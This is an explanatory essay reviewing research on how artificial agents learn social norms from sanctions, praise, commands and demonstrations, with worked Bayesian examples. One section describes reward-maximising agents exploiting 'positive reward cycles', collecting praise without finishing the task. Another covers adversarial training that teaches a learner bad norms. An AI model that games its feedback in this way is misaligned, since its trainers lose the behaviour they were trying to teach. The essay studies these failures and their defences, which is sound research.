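A beam that deducts 35 points is a crude stand-in for the ways people correct each other. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) introduces a framework called Nest that adds gentler signals. A "tell" is an explicit message that links a behaviour to its likely punishment or reward. A "hint" is an indirect sign of someone's attitude, such as coldness towards a person who is coughing in a café.

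The simulated pandemic used to test Nest has 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. Agents move between home, a park, a café and a vaccination clinic. The simulation starts with a norm that infected agents must stay out of public places. Healthy agents can force violators into quarantine, which reduces a violator's reward by one point. A tell is a warning of quarantine, with 50% of its weight, while the warning in a hint has 30%. Agents can also learn from signals they see others receive.

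Five societies used different mixtures of signals. In all but the first, signals were equally frequent. The Penalty society used quarantine alone, while the last three replaced almost half of the quarantines with something softer. The results are averages over 20 runs:

| Society | Signals | Healthy | Dead | Vaccinated | Infected agents who stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | None | 46% | 41% | 82% | 61% |
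| Penalty | Quarantine | 78% | 20% | 37% | 96% |
| Tell | Quarantine and tells | 76% | 21% | 35% | 95% |
| Emote | Quarantine and expressed emotions | 67% | 29% | 33% | 95% |
| Nest | Quarantine and hints | 98% | 2% | 94% | 99% |

The Nest society did best on every measure, including how often agents achieved their own goals. Tzeng and colleagues conclude that hints help norms emerge faster. But softer signals did not always help. Replacing quarantines with tells changed almost nothing, and replacing them with expressed emotions made the society less healthy.

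In Nest, a hint is both an immediate feeling of approval or disapproval and a warning about the future, whereas a tell is only a warning and an emotion is only a feeling. The societies received the same number of signals, but a hint affected an agent's rewards in more ways than a tell did, so the experiment can't show whether the subtlety of hints made any difference.

The vaccination figures are also hard to interpret. No norm required vaccination, and the rate fell from 82% to 37% once agents could quarantine each other. The quarantine norm bars infected agents from the clinic as well as the café, which may have deterred some from getting vaccinated, but the same norm applied in the Nest society, where 94% got vaccinated.

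Real hints are easy to misread. Tzeng and colleagues give the example of a woman with symptoms who takes a man's coldness as a reaction to her presence in public, and they note that she may be wrong. Their simulated agents never face this problem, because every signal is honest and every agent understands it. The agents therefore learn much the same thing from a hint as they would from a small fine.

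### If a norm is a pattern of sanctions

None of these agents represents what any other agent believes to be right, and according to one theory of norms, they don't need to. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) hold that a behaviour is normative when a "generically conventional" pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. They use "sanction" to mean anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval, including praise. A pattern is conventional if people repeat it because of precedent, as English speakers do when they answer the phone with "hello". It is generic if it holds among strangers across a whole society, not just within a family or a group of friends.

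If Leibo and colleagues are right, a learner that can predict what a community will sanction, and in which contexts, has learned the community's norms, whatever individual members privately think. They argue that norms don't depend on anyone's idiosyncratic beliefs, and that individuals can't change a norm on their own. A library's ban on phone calls still applies even if a librarian secretly thinks the calls are harmless. Similarly, planting blue was the norm in the groups that settled on blue berries, but a newcomer would not have found that norm by looking at the members' tastes.

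People may also sanction behaviour without holding a moral belief about it. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes that much enforcement happens because people feel good when they see familiar behaviour and bad when they see unfamiliar behaviour, and are friendly or unfriendly accordingly. If she is right, a robot that inferred a moral belief from every frown would often attribute beliefs to people who didn't hold them.

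In reinforcement learning, a punishment is a number that lowers the target's reward, so one could object that an agent which merely avoids punishments hasn't learned norms. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats a sanction as meaningful content rather than a penalty. The sanction changes what people expect and do after they see or hear about it. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully, the prime minister suffers nothing, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers ought to behave.

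One test of sensitivity to sanctions applies to an agent that chooses its actions by predicting how a situation would usually continue, as a language model does. The tester adds to the agent's memory an episode in which somebody did action A and somebody else responded with signal S. If this makes the agent less likely to do A in that context, it is sensitive to S as a sanction. S does not have to be unpleasant in itself, and the agent has to learn from its culture whether S expresses approval or disapproval.

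The Classifier Norm Model's classifier learns from sanctions on others, much as the friend does, but the model's designers decided what a beam means, and the agent complies because being hit reduces its reward. Leibo worked on that model and on the taboo berries. He and his colleagues now argue that a theory of norms can do without such rewards. They predict that newcomers will adopt a population's norms by observing its sanctions. Researchers have begun to test this prediction by giving language-model agents arbitrary norms to learn.

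### What the pattern leaves out

A pattern of sanctions shows how a community enforces its norms, but the same pattern can come from very different states of mind. In a group whose norm is to plant blue berries, the public record shows agents punishing anyone who plants red, and it would look the same whether or not they all loved blue berries. A newcomer that only wants to avoid punishment can ignore this difference. But a newcomer that wants to know whether the group would welcome a proposal to switch to red needs to know what the members want, which the record doesn't show.

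Leibo and colleagues could accept all of this, since they are defining norms, not beliefs. The remaining disagreement is about what a learner needs to know. A learner that knows only the pattern of sanctions may be able to predict how strangers will usually react, but not whether a rule will survive once people find out that their neighbours dislike it too.

An agent that learns to predict disapproval can also mistake a personal dislike for a norm. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a commentary on Heyes's account, contrasts "I do not like your behavior" with "Your behavior is inappropriate." Either remark might make someone stop, but only the second is a claim that the behaviour breaks a standard. An agent that records both as disapproval can tell them apart only if it notices that other people don't share the dislike.

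The Classifier Norm Model would have nothing to learn from if nobody enforced a norm, and Malle and colleagues' definition allows for such norms. People can learn a norm without seeing any enforcement. In the experiments of *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, the first participants learned that an action, such as eating poisonous berries, was inadvisable. They passed this on to others, who passed it on in turn. Participants increasingly gave bare instructions like "Don't eat the purple berries!" instead of descriptive information. By the fourth generation, people reliably inferred that the action was impermissible and that anyone who did it would be subject to punishment.

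A defender of the sanction theory could count an instruction like this as a sanction, in the broad sense that Leibo and colleagues give the word, because it conveys disapproval. But the more kinds of talk count as sanctions, the more a learner has to understand what the speaker means. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this in their example of car horns. Drivers honk both to rebuke each other and to warn of danger, and people usually work out from context which the driver intended. The simulated agents don't have to, because the designers told them in advance which events were sanctions.

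## Do artificial agents treat praise as a reward or as a message?

In the berry and pollution games, simulated agents punished each other. A person can also train an agent directly by watching it and giving positive or negative signals after its actions. This person, called the trainer, has a target policy in mind, which is the behaviour the agent has to learn from the signals.

An artificial agent can treat praise as a reward to maximize or as a message that gives evidence of what the trainer wants. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) discusses several algorithms, dating from 2001 to 2017, that differ on this point.

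### Four ways to use approval

An agent that treats approval as a reward chooses its actions to maximise the total it expects to receive:

f₁ + γf₂ + γ²f₃ + …

Here f₁ is the trainer's feedback on the next action, f₂ the feedback on the one after that, and so on. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later feedback count for less. This approach has had some success in controlling a prosthetic arm and in teaching a program to behave in an online chat room. But the chat-room users gave less feedback over time, which caused difficulties for the researchers. If people stop praising a behaviour because they have come to expect it, an agent that maximises praise has less reason to continue it.

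TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats each of the trainer's reactions as a sample of how good an action is in a given situation. From these samples, the agent learns a function R(s, a) that predicts the feedback for action a in state s, and it takes whichever action has the highest prediction. It looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't plan how to collect more praise later. When an agent acts many times a second, it can be unclear which action the trainer meant, so TAMER divides each signal among the most recent actions.

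COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm. It treats feedback as a comment on how an action compares with what the agent usually does. The mathematical form of this comparison is the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. Suppose a robot can take three routes to a shelf, worth 2, 5 and 10 to the trainer. If it nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about 5 − 2 = 3, so a trainer who follows the advantage function would praise the robot for taking it. Once the robot has switched to the best route, the middle one has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5, and the trainer would scold the robot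 for taking it. An action that the robot always takes has an advantage of zero, so the trainer praises it less as it becomes a habit.

COACH uses the feedback f in place of the advantage. After each action, it changes the policy's parameters θ by:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to move the parameters to raise that probability, and α sets the size of the step. Praise makes the action more likely and scolding makes it less likely, while silence (f = 0) changes nothing. A trainer can therefore stop praising a behaviour without the agent unlearning it.

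Loftin and colleagues' algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), treats each signal as evidence of which policy the trainer wants. It uses Bayes' rule, which in this case takes the form:

P(π* | feedback) ∝ P(π*) × the product of P(f | s, a, π*) over all actions so far

π* is a candidate for the target policy, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The likelihood also includes parameters for how often the trainer gives explicit praise or criticism, and the agent can learn these from experience.

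The trainer's habits determine what silence means. If a trainer praises 20% of right actions, scolds 80% of wrong ones and otherwise stays silent, silence follows 80% of right actions and 20% of wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that the action was right by 4. If the trainer instead praises 80% of right actions and scolds 20% of wrong ones, silence divides those odds by 4. The Classifier Norm Model, by contrast, counted every silence as approval.

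### Does praise depend on what the learner did before?

TAMER and SABL both assume that a trainer's reaction to an action doesn't depend on how the agent has been behaving. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues asked paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain squares. Participants learned beforehand that their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the squares but was longer than necessary. Participants gave feedback on each step from −50 to 50, using a scale that included electric shocks, scolding, praise and treats.

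The first step of the third round was the same for everyone. On average, people gave that step +9.8 if their dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. They approved of the same action only when it improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

The advantage function does not fit these numbers exactly. A dog that always takes the "alright" route does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so the feedback should be about zero. The mismatch may be because participants were annoyed that the dog was making no progress. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence for the formula in COACH.

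MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler ones but failed at the two that built on earlier lessons.

In one scenario, praise made TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer gave the robot a burst of rewards for staying still when a ball was in view. When the trainer later gave a single reward for the same behaviour, the robot drove off. TAMER predicts how much feedback an action will get, so the smaller reward lowered its prediction for staying still, which fell below its prediction for driving forward. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes that behaviour more likely.

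This comparison was informal. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who used the training strategies that COACH is meant to support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to agents that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

### A loop that earns praise

An agent that maximises approval can learn to repeat part of a task forever. Suppose a librarian is teaching a robot to take a returned book from the desk and put it on its shelf. She gives it +1 for picking up the book and +1 for shelving it, which ends the lesson. If it puts the book back on the desk, she gives it −0.5. With γ set to 0.9, finishing the task earns:

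1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

Picking up the book and putting it back earns 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the robot ends up where it started. If it does this over and over, the total is:

0.55 + 0.9² × 0.55 + 0.9⁴ × 0.55 + … = 0.55 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 2.9

The robot therefore earns more reward by picking up the same book repeatedly than by shelving it. This is a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that returns the agent to its starting point with a net gain in reward.

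An agent that reads the same feedback as a message avoids this problem, because it infers that picking up the book and shelving it are right and putting it back is wrong. TAMER also avoids this particular loop, because once it is holding the book it predicts +1 for shelving it and −0.5 for putting it back. The librarian could fix the problem for the praise-maximiser too, by changing the penalty for putting the book back from −0.5 to −1 or by praising only the finished job.

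### How people teach

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used these loops to find out what people expect of a learner. Trainers who think of their feedback as an incentive should avoid loops that give the learner a net reward, or remove them when the learner starts to exploit them, while trainers who think of it as a message have no reason to do either.

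In the first experiment, 39 people trained a "school" of virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. They saw each dog take a single step and responded with anything from a mild shock to treats. Thirty-six of the 39 people gave feedback that contained at least one positive reward cycle. With each step scored from −1 to 1, a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden earned an average total of +1.20.

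A follow-up with 80 people tested whether the type of feedback mattered. Half could use only physical rewards and punishments (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit), and half only praise and scolding. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people produced a loop, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group. People seem to use a biscuit to say "correct", much as they use the words "good dog".

But people used praise to mean different things. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and so used praise to mark what was permitted. A learner that took their praise to mean "this is the right thing to do" could conclude that it should walk backwards. Any agent that learns norms from praise faces the same ambiguity between what is permitted and what is required.

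A second set of experiments showed people a dog that improved regardless of what they did. After the dog had performed perfectly for two days of game time, people still gave the six-step loop a total reward of +0.67 on average. After seven perfect days, the average total was no longer distinguishable from zero. Rewards for the correct steps along the path shrank, as COACH assumes. But they didn't disappear, even though an action the dog has mastered should have an advantage of zero.

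Finally, in three experiments with 180 people each, participants trained real learning algorithms. Four of the six algorithms maximised reward. The other two were "action-signalling" learners, which, much like SABL, use Bayes' rule to infer the target policy from feedback. Participants taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but were much more successful at teaching the action-signalling learners the whole task. The reward-maximisers tended to walk around collecting praise and never enter the house.

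A simulated trainer that used feedback as an incentive could teach the task to all six reward-maximisers, so it was not too hard for them. When reward-maximisers exploited people's rewards, Ho and colleagues found no sign that people reduced praise for the correct steps more than they did with other learners. The pattern was similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the carpet.

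Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments to communicate. But some trainers may have intended to set incentives, done it badly, and not understood why the learner kept going round in circles. The difference hardly matters to someone designing an agent, because an agent that maximises praise gets stuck either way. The participants also knew that the dogs and children were virtual, and they were teaching a route rather than a norm.

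### What each method takes for granted about the trainer

Each method infers some of what is in the trainer's mind and fixes the rest by assumption:

| Method | What it infers about the trainer | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval as reward | Nothing beyond which actions earn approval | The trainer wants whatever earns the most approval in total |
| TAMER | How the trainer will react to each action | The trainer's reactions don't change as the agent improves |
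| COACH | Nothing explicit, as feedback changes the policy directly | The trainer compares each action with what the agent usually does |
| SABL | The target policy, and how often the trainer praises or criticises | The trainer's reactions don't depend on the agent's past behaviour |
| Action-signalling learner | The target policy | The trainer tends to reward correct actions and punish incorrect ones |

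SABL and the action-signalling learner represent the trainer's intention as a target policy, but this intention is not a normative belief. A dog owner can want her dog to stay off the flowerbeds without thinking that dogs in general ought to. An agent that has inferred the target policy knows what this trainer wants from it, but not whether the trainer thinks anyone else must do the same.

COACH assumes the trainer keeps track of how good the agent is, but the agent has no estimate of what the trainer believes about it. If a librarian thinks a robot is new even though it has been reshelving books for a year, she may praise it for things it mastered long ago. COACH would treat this praise as a sign that the robot had just done better than usual.

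### Punishment as a message

In four experiments, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people also look for a message in the punishments that others give. Participants expected harmless punishments that communicated something to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations they preferred the harmless kind. They also expected the recipient to learn more when the message was easier to infer. These expectations don't establish that harmless punishments change behaviour as well as harmful ones do.

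An agent that measures a sanction by how much reward it takes away treats a harmless punishment as almost no punishment. A librarian who just stands beside a man talking on his phone takes nothing away from him, yet he and everyone watching may understand exactly what she means.

Different punishments can also send different messages. Mott and Solomon (2025), in *Undoing harm*, distinguish punishments that aim to undo a harmful action from those that aim to harm the person who did it. For example, a library could make a reader reshelve the books he scattered, or ban him for a week. Across three studies, people expected offenders to improve more after a punishment that undid the harm. Their predictions depended on which kind of punishment the offender believed he had received, even when he was mistaken. Columbia Business School's *Why People Prefer Creative Punishments* reports that people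 see "creative" punishments as less harsh but more educational and more likely to prevent a repeat.

Onlookers also learn from punishment. *Crime Because Punishment* reports four experiments, with 890 participants in total, which suggest that people take punishment as a signal that an act was harmful and use it as a cue for their own moral judgements. Observers can also turn against the punisher, because punishment sometimes undermines an authority's legitimacy (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025, *What people learn from punishment*).

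### Why praise can count against a requirement

Malle and colleagues observed that praise is more common for doing more than a norm requires than for mere compliance. It is therefore a mistake to treat praise as blame with the sign reversed, as most of these training methods do, when an agent has to learn what is required.

Suppose the library robot sees a volunteer carry an elderly reader's books to the door, and the librarian praises her warmly. The robot already knows that carrying the books is allowed, but gives even odds to whether volunteers are required to do it or it is optional. It assumes that the librarian would praise the act with probability 0.1 if it is required and 0.4 if it is optional. These numbers are only for illustration. After the praise, the probability that the act is required becomes:

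(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

The praise lowers the probability that the volunteer is only doing her job, from 0.5 to 0.2. If the librarian had said nothing, that probability would have risen slightly, to 0.6, because silence is more likely when the volunteer is only doing her job.

Now suppose that another volunteer lets a reader struggle with her books, and the librarian scolds him. If the probability of this is 0.6 when helping is required and 0.05 when it is optional, the scolding raises the probability of a requirement from 0.5 to:

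(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.3 / 0.325 ≈ 0.92

In this example, praise for helping is evidence against a requirement to help, while blame for not helping is evidence for one, so praise and blame are not mirror images. A robot that did whatever earned praise would help readers with their books, which is fine, but it might also scold volunteers who don't help, or neglect required jobs that nobody gets praised for.

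Praise does help to rule out prohibitions. The robot might start out thinking the act is equally likely to be required, optional or forbidden, and assume that the librarian would praise a forbidden act with probability 0.01. After the praise, the probability that the act is required is about 0.20, that it is optional 0.78, and that it is forbidden 0.02. The praise is strong evidence that the act is allowed, but it is still evidence against a requirement.

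*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) explains that judgements of wrongness, blame, punishment and praise differ in how much weight they give to an action's outcome and to the mind of the person who did it, so a learner needs a separate likelihood for each. The strength of blame can also mislead the learner. Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out that a costly punishment for an ambiguous transgression might seem disproportionate and therefore unfair. So if the librarian gives a volunteer only a mild telling-off, the norm may be weak, or she may be unsure whether he broke it.

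The figures of 0.1 and 0.4 would also be wrong for a beginner. Parents praise a two-year-old for using the toilet, even though they will soon require it. If the volunteer is on her first day, the librarian might praise a required act with probability 0.6 and an optional one with probability 0.4. The same compliment would then raise the probability that the act is required from 0.5 to 0.6.

To choose between these figures, the robot needs to know what the librarian thinks of the volunteer. People take such beliefs into account when they receive praise. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies in which people took praise well and criticism badly when they thought the teacher didn't know how able they were. When they thought the teacher did know, the pattern reversed, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests that the teacher expected little. The action-signalling learner can't reproduce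 this, because its feedback model depends only on whether an action was correct. Ho and colleagues suggest adding the teacher's belief about the learner's competence to the model.

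## How do agents learn norms from demands, instructions and authority?

A demand often names the action it is about, while a learner who is praised or punished has to work out which action prompted the response. In the worked example from Savarimuthu and colleagues, eating and littering both came before every sanction, so the newcomer had to ask a neighbour which of them was banned. If a punisher had shouted "Stop littering!" instead of just yelling, the newcomer could have learned from a single event that littering was banned.

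### What a demand adds to a sanction

A demand also implies that the other person owes compliance. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) explains this by separating two kinds of expectation. A descriptive expectation is a prediction. If you expect a friend to have a beer because she always does, you may be surprised when she doesn't, but not bothered. Violating a normative expectation leads to blame, a sanction or a request for justification. If your friend keeps his seat on the subway while an older person stands, you may feel entitled to tell him off.

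A learner can therefore infer from a demand that the speaker is displeased, that she thinks the action ought to be done, and that she presents herself as entitled to insist on it. The learner may wrongly believe that she is entitled, because anyone can use the tone of a person in charge. A demand may also leave the rule unstated. For example, someone who says "Why are you on the phone in here?" is asking the caller to justify himself, which makes sense only if he was not supposed to be on the phone.

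Fernandez Castro and colleagues sketch how a robot could use normative expectations. Their example is Rackham, a robot that guided visitors around a space museum from 2002 to 2005. If the visitor stops following, the robot should stop, look back and wait, then go over and ask whether everything is all right. If the visitor calls "Wait for me!", the robot should recognise that it has broken an expectation, apologise and slow down. They have not implemented this framework. The designers would supply the expectations, so the robot could use a demand to notice that it had broken a norm it already knew, but not to learn a new one.

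### When does a command become a norm?

EMIL-A is a design for agents that learn norms partly from what others tell them. Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2010), in *The Immergence of Norms in Agent Worlds*, define norms as prescriptive commands that agents recognise, represent and reason about. Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013) distinguish a norm's emergence in behaviour from its "immergence", when agents form a mental representation of it. According to Conte and colleagues, norms emerge only to the extent that they immerge.

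EMIL-A's norm recogniser sorts inputs into types such as requests, commands, evaluations and sanctions. These inputs count as evidence for a candidate norm, and once the evidence passes a threshold, the agent forms a belief that the norm exists. It can then reason about the norm and pass it on by telling others or acting on it.

This normative belief is the learner's belief that the norm holds in the community, and it doesn't include an estimate of what any particular speaker thinks. Repetition also makes a threshold easy to pass. If one agent issues a command and four others repeat it, a newcomer that only counts inputs has five pieces of evidence, although all of them come from the same source.

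A framework published in 2015 adds a check between detecting a norm and adopting it. It is meant for agents that detect several norms in the same event and have to decide which are credible. The agent gives each norm a trust value based on five factors:

- the adoption ratio, or how widely other agents have adopted the norm;
- authority;
- reputation;
- the norm's salience;
- the risk of adopting it.

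It then emulates, adopts or ignores the norm. A related version first rates how trustworthy the neighbouring agents are, then combines the adoption ratio, the risk and the salience. Both versions are conceptual. They also seem to mix the question of whether the community has a norm with the question of whether to follow it. The risk of adopting a norm presumably bears only on the second.

Bayes' rule shows how authority can bear on whether a norm exists. Suppose the library robot gives a probability of 0.2 to a ban on phone calls, and then hears someone tell a caller, "No phones in here!" The numbers are only for illustration:

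| Speaker | Chance of saying this if there is a ban | Chance if there is no ban | Robot's new probability of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Another reader | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
| Practical joker | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The librarian's words are stronger evidence of a ban because she would rarely say them if there were none. A learner that weights every speaker equally loses this information.

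Authorities can also create rules. If the head librarian announces that the library bans phone calls from today, her announcement creates the ban rather than describing an existing rule, which she could get wrong. The robot therefore needs to know what each speaker has the power to decide. The head librarian can decide whether readers may use phones, but a reader can decide only things like who may borrow his pen.

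### A robot that learns what belongs to whom

Ownership gives many people this kind of limited authority. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) built a system that learns ownership rules from what people tell it, and ran it on a Baxter robot, in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*. They imagine a robot that picks up a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The speaker has told the robot that the mug belongs to Casey and that, for this reason, the robot should not pick it up.

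The system stores these separately, as a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and a set of general rules. The rules can only forbid actions, and the robot assumes that it may do anything they don't forbid. It has a different algorithm for each kind of instruction:

- **A prohibition on one object ("Don't throw this away").** The robot starts with a rule against throwing anything away. It then adds conditions, such as "if it belongs to someone", to find a version that covers this object but few of the objects it knows it may throw away.
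- **A permission for one object ("You can throw this away").** The robot finds the rules that wrongly forbid the action. From each one it carves out an exception that includes this object and as few forbidden objects as possible.
- **A general prohibition ("Don't touch my stuff!").** The robot adopts the rule, but narrows it if it clashes with permissions the robot already has. The speaker may have meant "while I'm using it".
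- **A general permission.** The robot narrows it to avoid known prohibitions, and then subtracts it from its existing rules.

The robot can also reason backwards from a prohibition to an owner:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot's only rule is that it must not throw away owned objects, and it assigns a probability of 0.3 to Casey owning a mug and 0 to anyone else owning it. The probability that throwing the mug away is forbidden is then also 0.3. If somebody tells the robot not to throw it away, the probability that Casey owns the mug becomes 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.

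One remark makes the robot certain that the action is forbidden, because it updates on the prohibition as a fact rather than on the fact that somebody stated it. The formula has no term for the chance that the speaker was mistaken, joking or lying.

A surprising prohibition could mean that the object has an owner or that the robot is missing a rule. Tan and colleagues use a simple heuristic to choose between these explanations. If more than 10% of the permissions and prohibitions people have given conflict with the robot's rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

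They tested the system in simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, each of whom owned five blocks. The robot had to learn not to throw away anything owned, not to pick up one person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. The figures below show how often the learned rules gave the right answer, averaged over 100 trials:

| Share of permissions given | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
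|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%. With less information, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even when they gave the right answers. In a separate test, the robot had to throw away all the blocks it was allowed to, while people corrected its errors. It made an average of 6.3 mistakes, compared with 15 for a robot that could not learn.

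In a video demonstration, one user stops the robot from throwing away a red object by telling it, "No Baxter, that's mine!" When a second user later asks it to discard an object that it believes belongs to the first user, the robot refuses and apologises. The second user then claims to be the object's only owner and repeats the command, and the robot throws the object away. It has learned that owners can decide what happens to their property, but it accepts anyone's claim about who the owner is.

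### Turning sentences into norms

People also teach norms by stating them before the learner has acted. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) presents a system that learns from sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom" and "People often sing at recitals." The system parses each sentence and fills in a frame with four slots: a behaviour, a context, an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible) and a prevalence, from "never" to "continuously".

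Because the system records evaluation and prevalence in separate slots, it can learn that nobody should steal even though people sometimes do. Olson and Forbus differ here from Malle and colleagues, who count something as a norm only if enough people both follow it and demand it.

The evaluation depends on the wording. "Should", "must" and a bare command such as "Sit in church" all mean obligatory, while "should not" and "do not" mean impermissible. "Can" and "may" mean optional, because people are assumed to be as specific as they can be. Someone who thought eating on the bus was required would not say only that you can do it. These mappings are heuristics and will sometimes fail, as when a host tells a guest "Have some cake" without imposing an obligation.

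Olson and Forbus trained the system on 235 sentences, 100 of which stated a norm. It recognised all 100 and wrongly found a norm in four of the others. It then correctly answered all 94 test questions, half about what people should do and half about what they do. But the questions covered the same norms as the training sentences, and the researchers had written or simplified many of those sentences themselves. The test shows that the system can learn norms stated in text, but it doesn't show that the system can apply them to new cases.

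The system uses belief functions to combine the evidence from each sentence, putting 0.9 of the weight on the stated evaluation and leaving 0.1 uncommitted, whoever the speaker is. In one example, a bus driver tells the system that it may eat on the bus, two friends tell it not to, a stranger tells it that it should, and a sign says that it can. The system ends up with almost equal support, about 0.47 each, for "optional" and "impermissible". Most people would go by the driver and the sign, because they are better sources for the rules on the bus. The system records who spoke but does not use this information, though a later version could.

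### Copying those who know the rules

Someone who knows the rules can also teach by example. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little describe a learner that treats its demonstrators as authorities whose every action reveals a norm. If it has seen only one action in a given situation, it records that action as obligatory. If it has seen several different actions there, it records each as permitted. It assumes all other actions are forbidden unless it has evidence to the contrary.

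Scheutz and Little tested this in a simulated supermarket, where the first task was to find the shopping baskets. The demonstrator was a reinforcement learner they had trained with penalties for breaking rules, for example by bumping into shelves. After 1,000 demonstrations, the new learner had an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it could have had a choice. With so few choices left, it completed the task nearly every time from the start, while an unconstrained learner needed about 1,500 practice runs to do well. Much of this advantage comes from the demonstrator, which had already been through 2,500 training runs.

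Most of the 278 "obligations" just describe the demonstrator's route. Supermarkets don't require customers to turn left at a particular tile, and Scheutz and Little accept that an action recorded as obligatory may simply be the best one.

A second algorithm, which worked at a higher level, had the same problem. It compared two complete shopping trips and looked for changes that both shoppers had made at shared locations. It inferred that shoppers must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying for what you take is a norm, but putting something in the basket is not, since a customer who finds nothing she wants can leave without buying anything. The algorithm inferred that rule because both shoppers had been given shopping lists.

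The learner never broke a norm in these tests, but this is guaranteed only if the demonstrators never break a norm themselves and actions always have the expected result. If one demonstrator pushed past another customer, the learner would record pushing as permitted there.

### Teaching a learner bad norms

A learner that counts commands as norms can learn bad norms from anyone who gives bad commands. The sentence-based system is especially vulnerable because it accepts an evaluation when the midpoint between the evaluation's support and its plausibility (the weight that does not contradict it) reaches 0.9, and one uncontradicted sentence brings this midpoint to 0.95. A single stranger could therefore teach it that stealing is obligatory. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that the system can't take a critical stance on what it learns.

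*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) addresses this with a later system that has five moral axioms no amount of teaching can override. Four prohibit harming others, treating them unfairly, hindering their freedom and hindering their access to resources. The fifth requires the system to help.

Suppose someone teaches the system that kicking dogs is good. The system looks for a connection between kicking a dog and one of its axioms. Its background knowledge includes the facts that a dog is an agent and that kicking an agent harms it, so it deduces that kicking a dog is impermissible. This deduction overrides anything it has been taught. If it finds no connection to an axiom, it adopts the norm it was taught.

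To test this, Olson and Forbus took descriptions of moral and conventional violations from studies of moral development and reversed the correct answers. In the resulting "Inverted World", hitting people is obligatory, and so is eating with your fingers. A good learner should reject the first rule and adopt the second, since table manners are a matter of local custom. The table shows how many norms each version of the system got right by this standard:

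| Type of norm | Without axioms | With axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions (27) | 0 | 27 |
| Moral obligations (7) | 0 | 1 |
| Conventions (75) | 75 | 74 |

The one convention that it wrongly rejected was about talking back to a teacher, which it classed as harm.

The axioms protected prohibitions much better than obligations because a ban on all harm forbids every specific way of causing harm, while an obligation to help does not make every specific way of helping obligatory. The system therefore can't deduce that it must share its lunch or assist an injured stranger, so it can't reject the instruction "you should not help someone that is injured". Olson and Forbus suggest splitting the obligation into narrower ones, such as donating once a year.

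The test also favoured the system in some respects. Where the original studies disagreed about whether a violation was moral or conventional, the researchers chose the label that fitted their axioms, and they added missing concepts to the knowledge base by hand. Axioms can also conflict. A surgeon who must cure a patient has to cut him, so the system could deduce that causing harm is both obligatory and forbidden. Olson and Forbus welcome such contradictions because they identify real moral dilemmas, but a robot would still need a way to choose between the conflicting duties.

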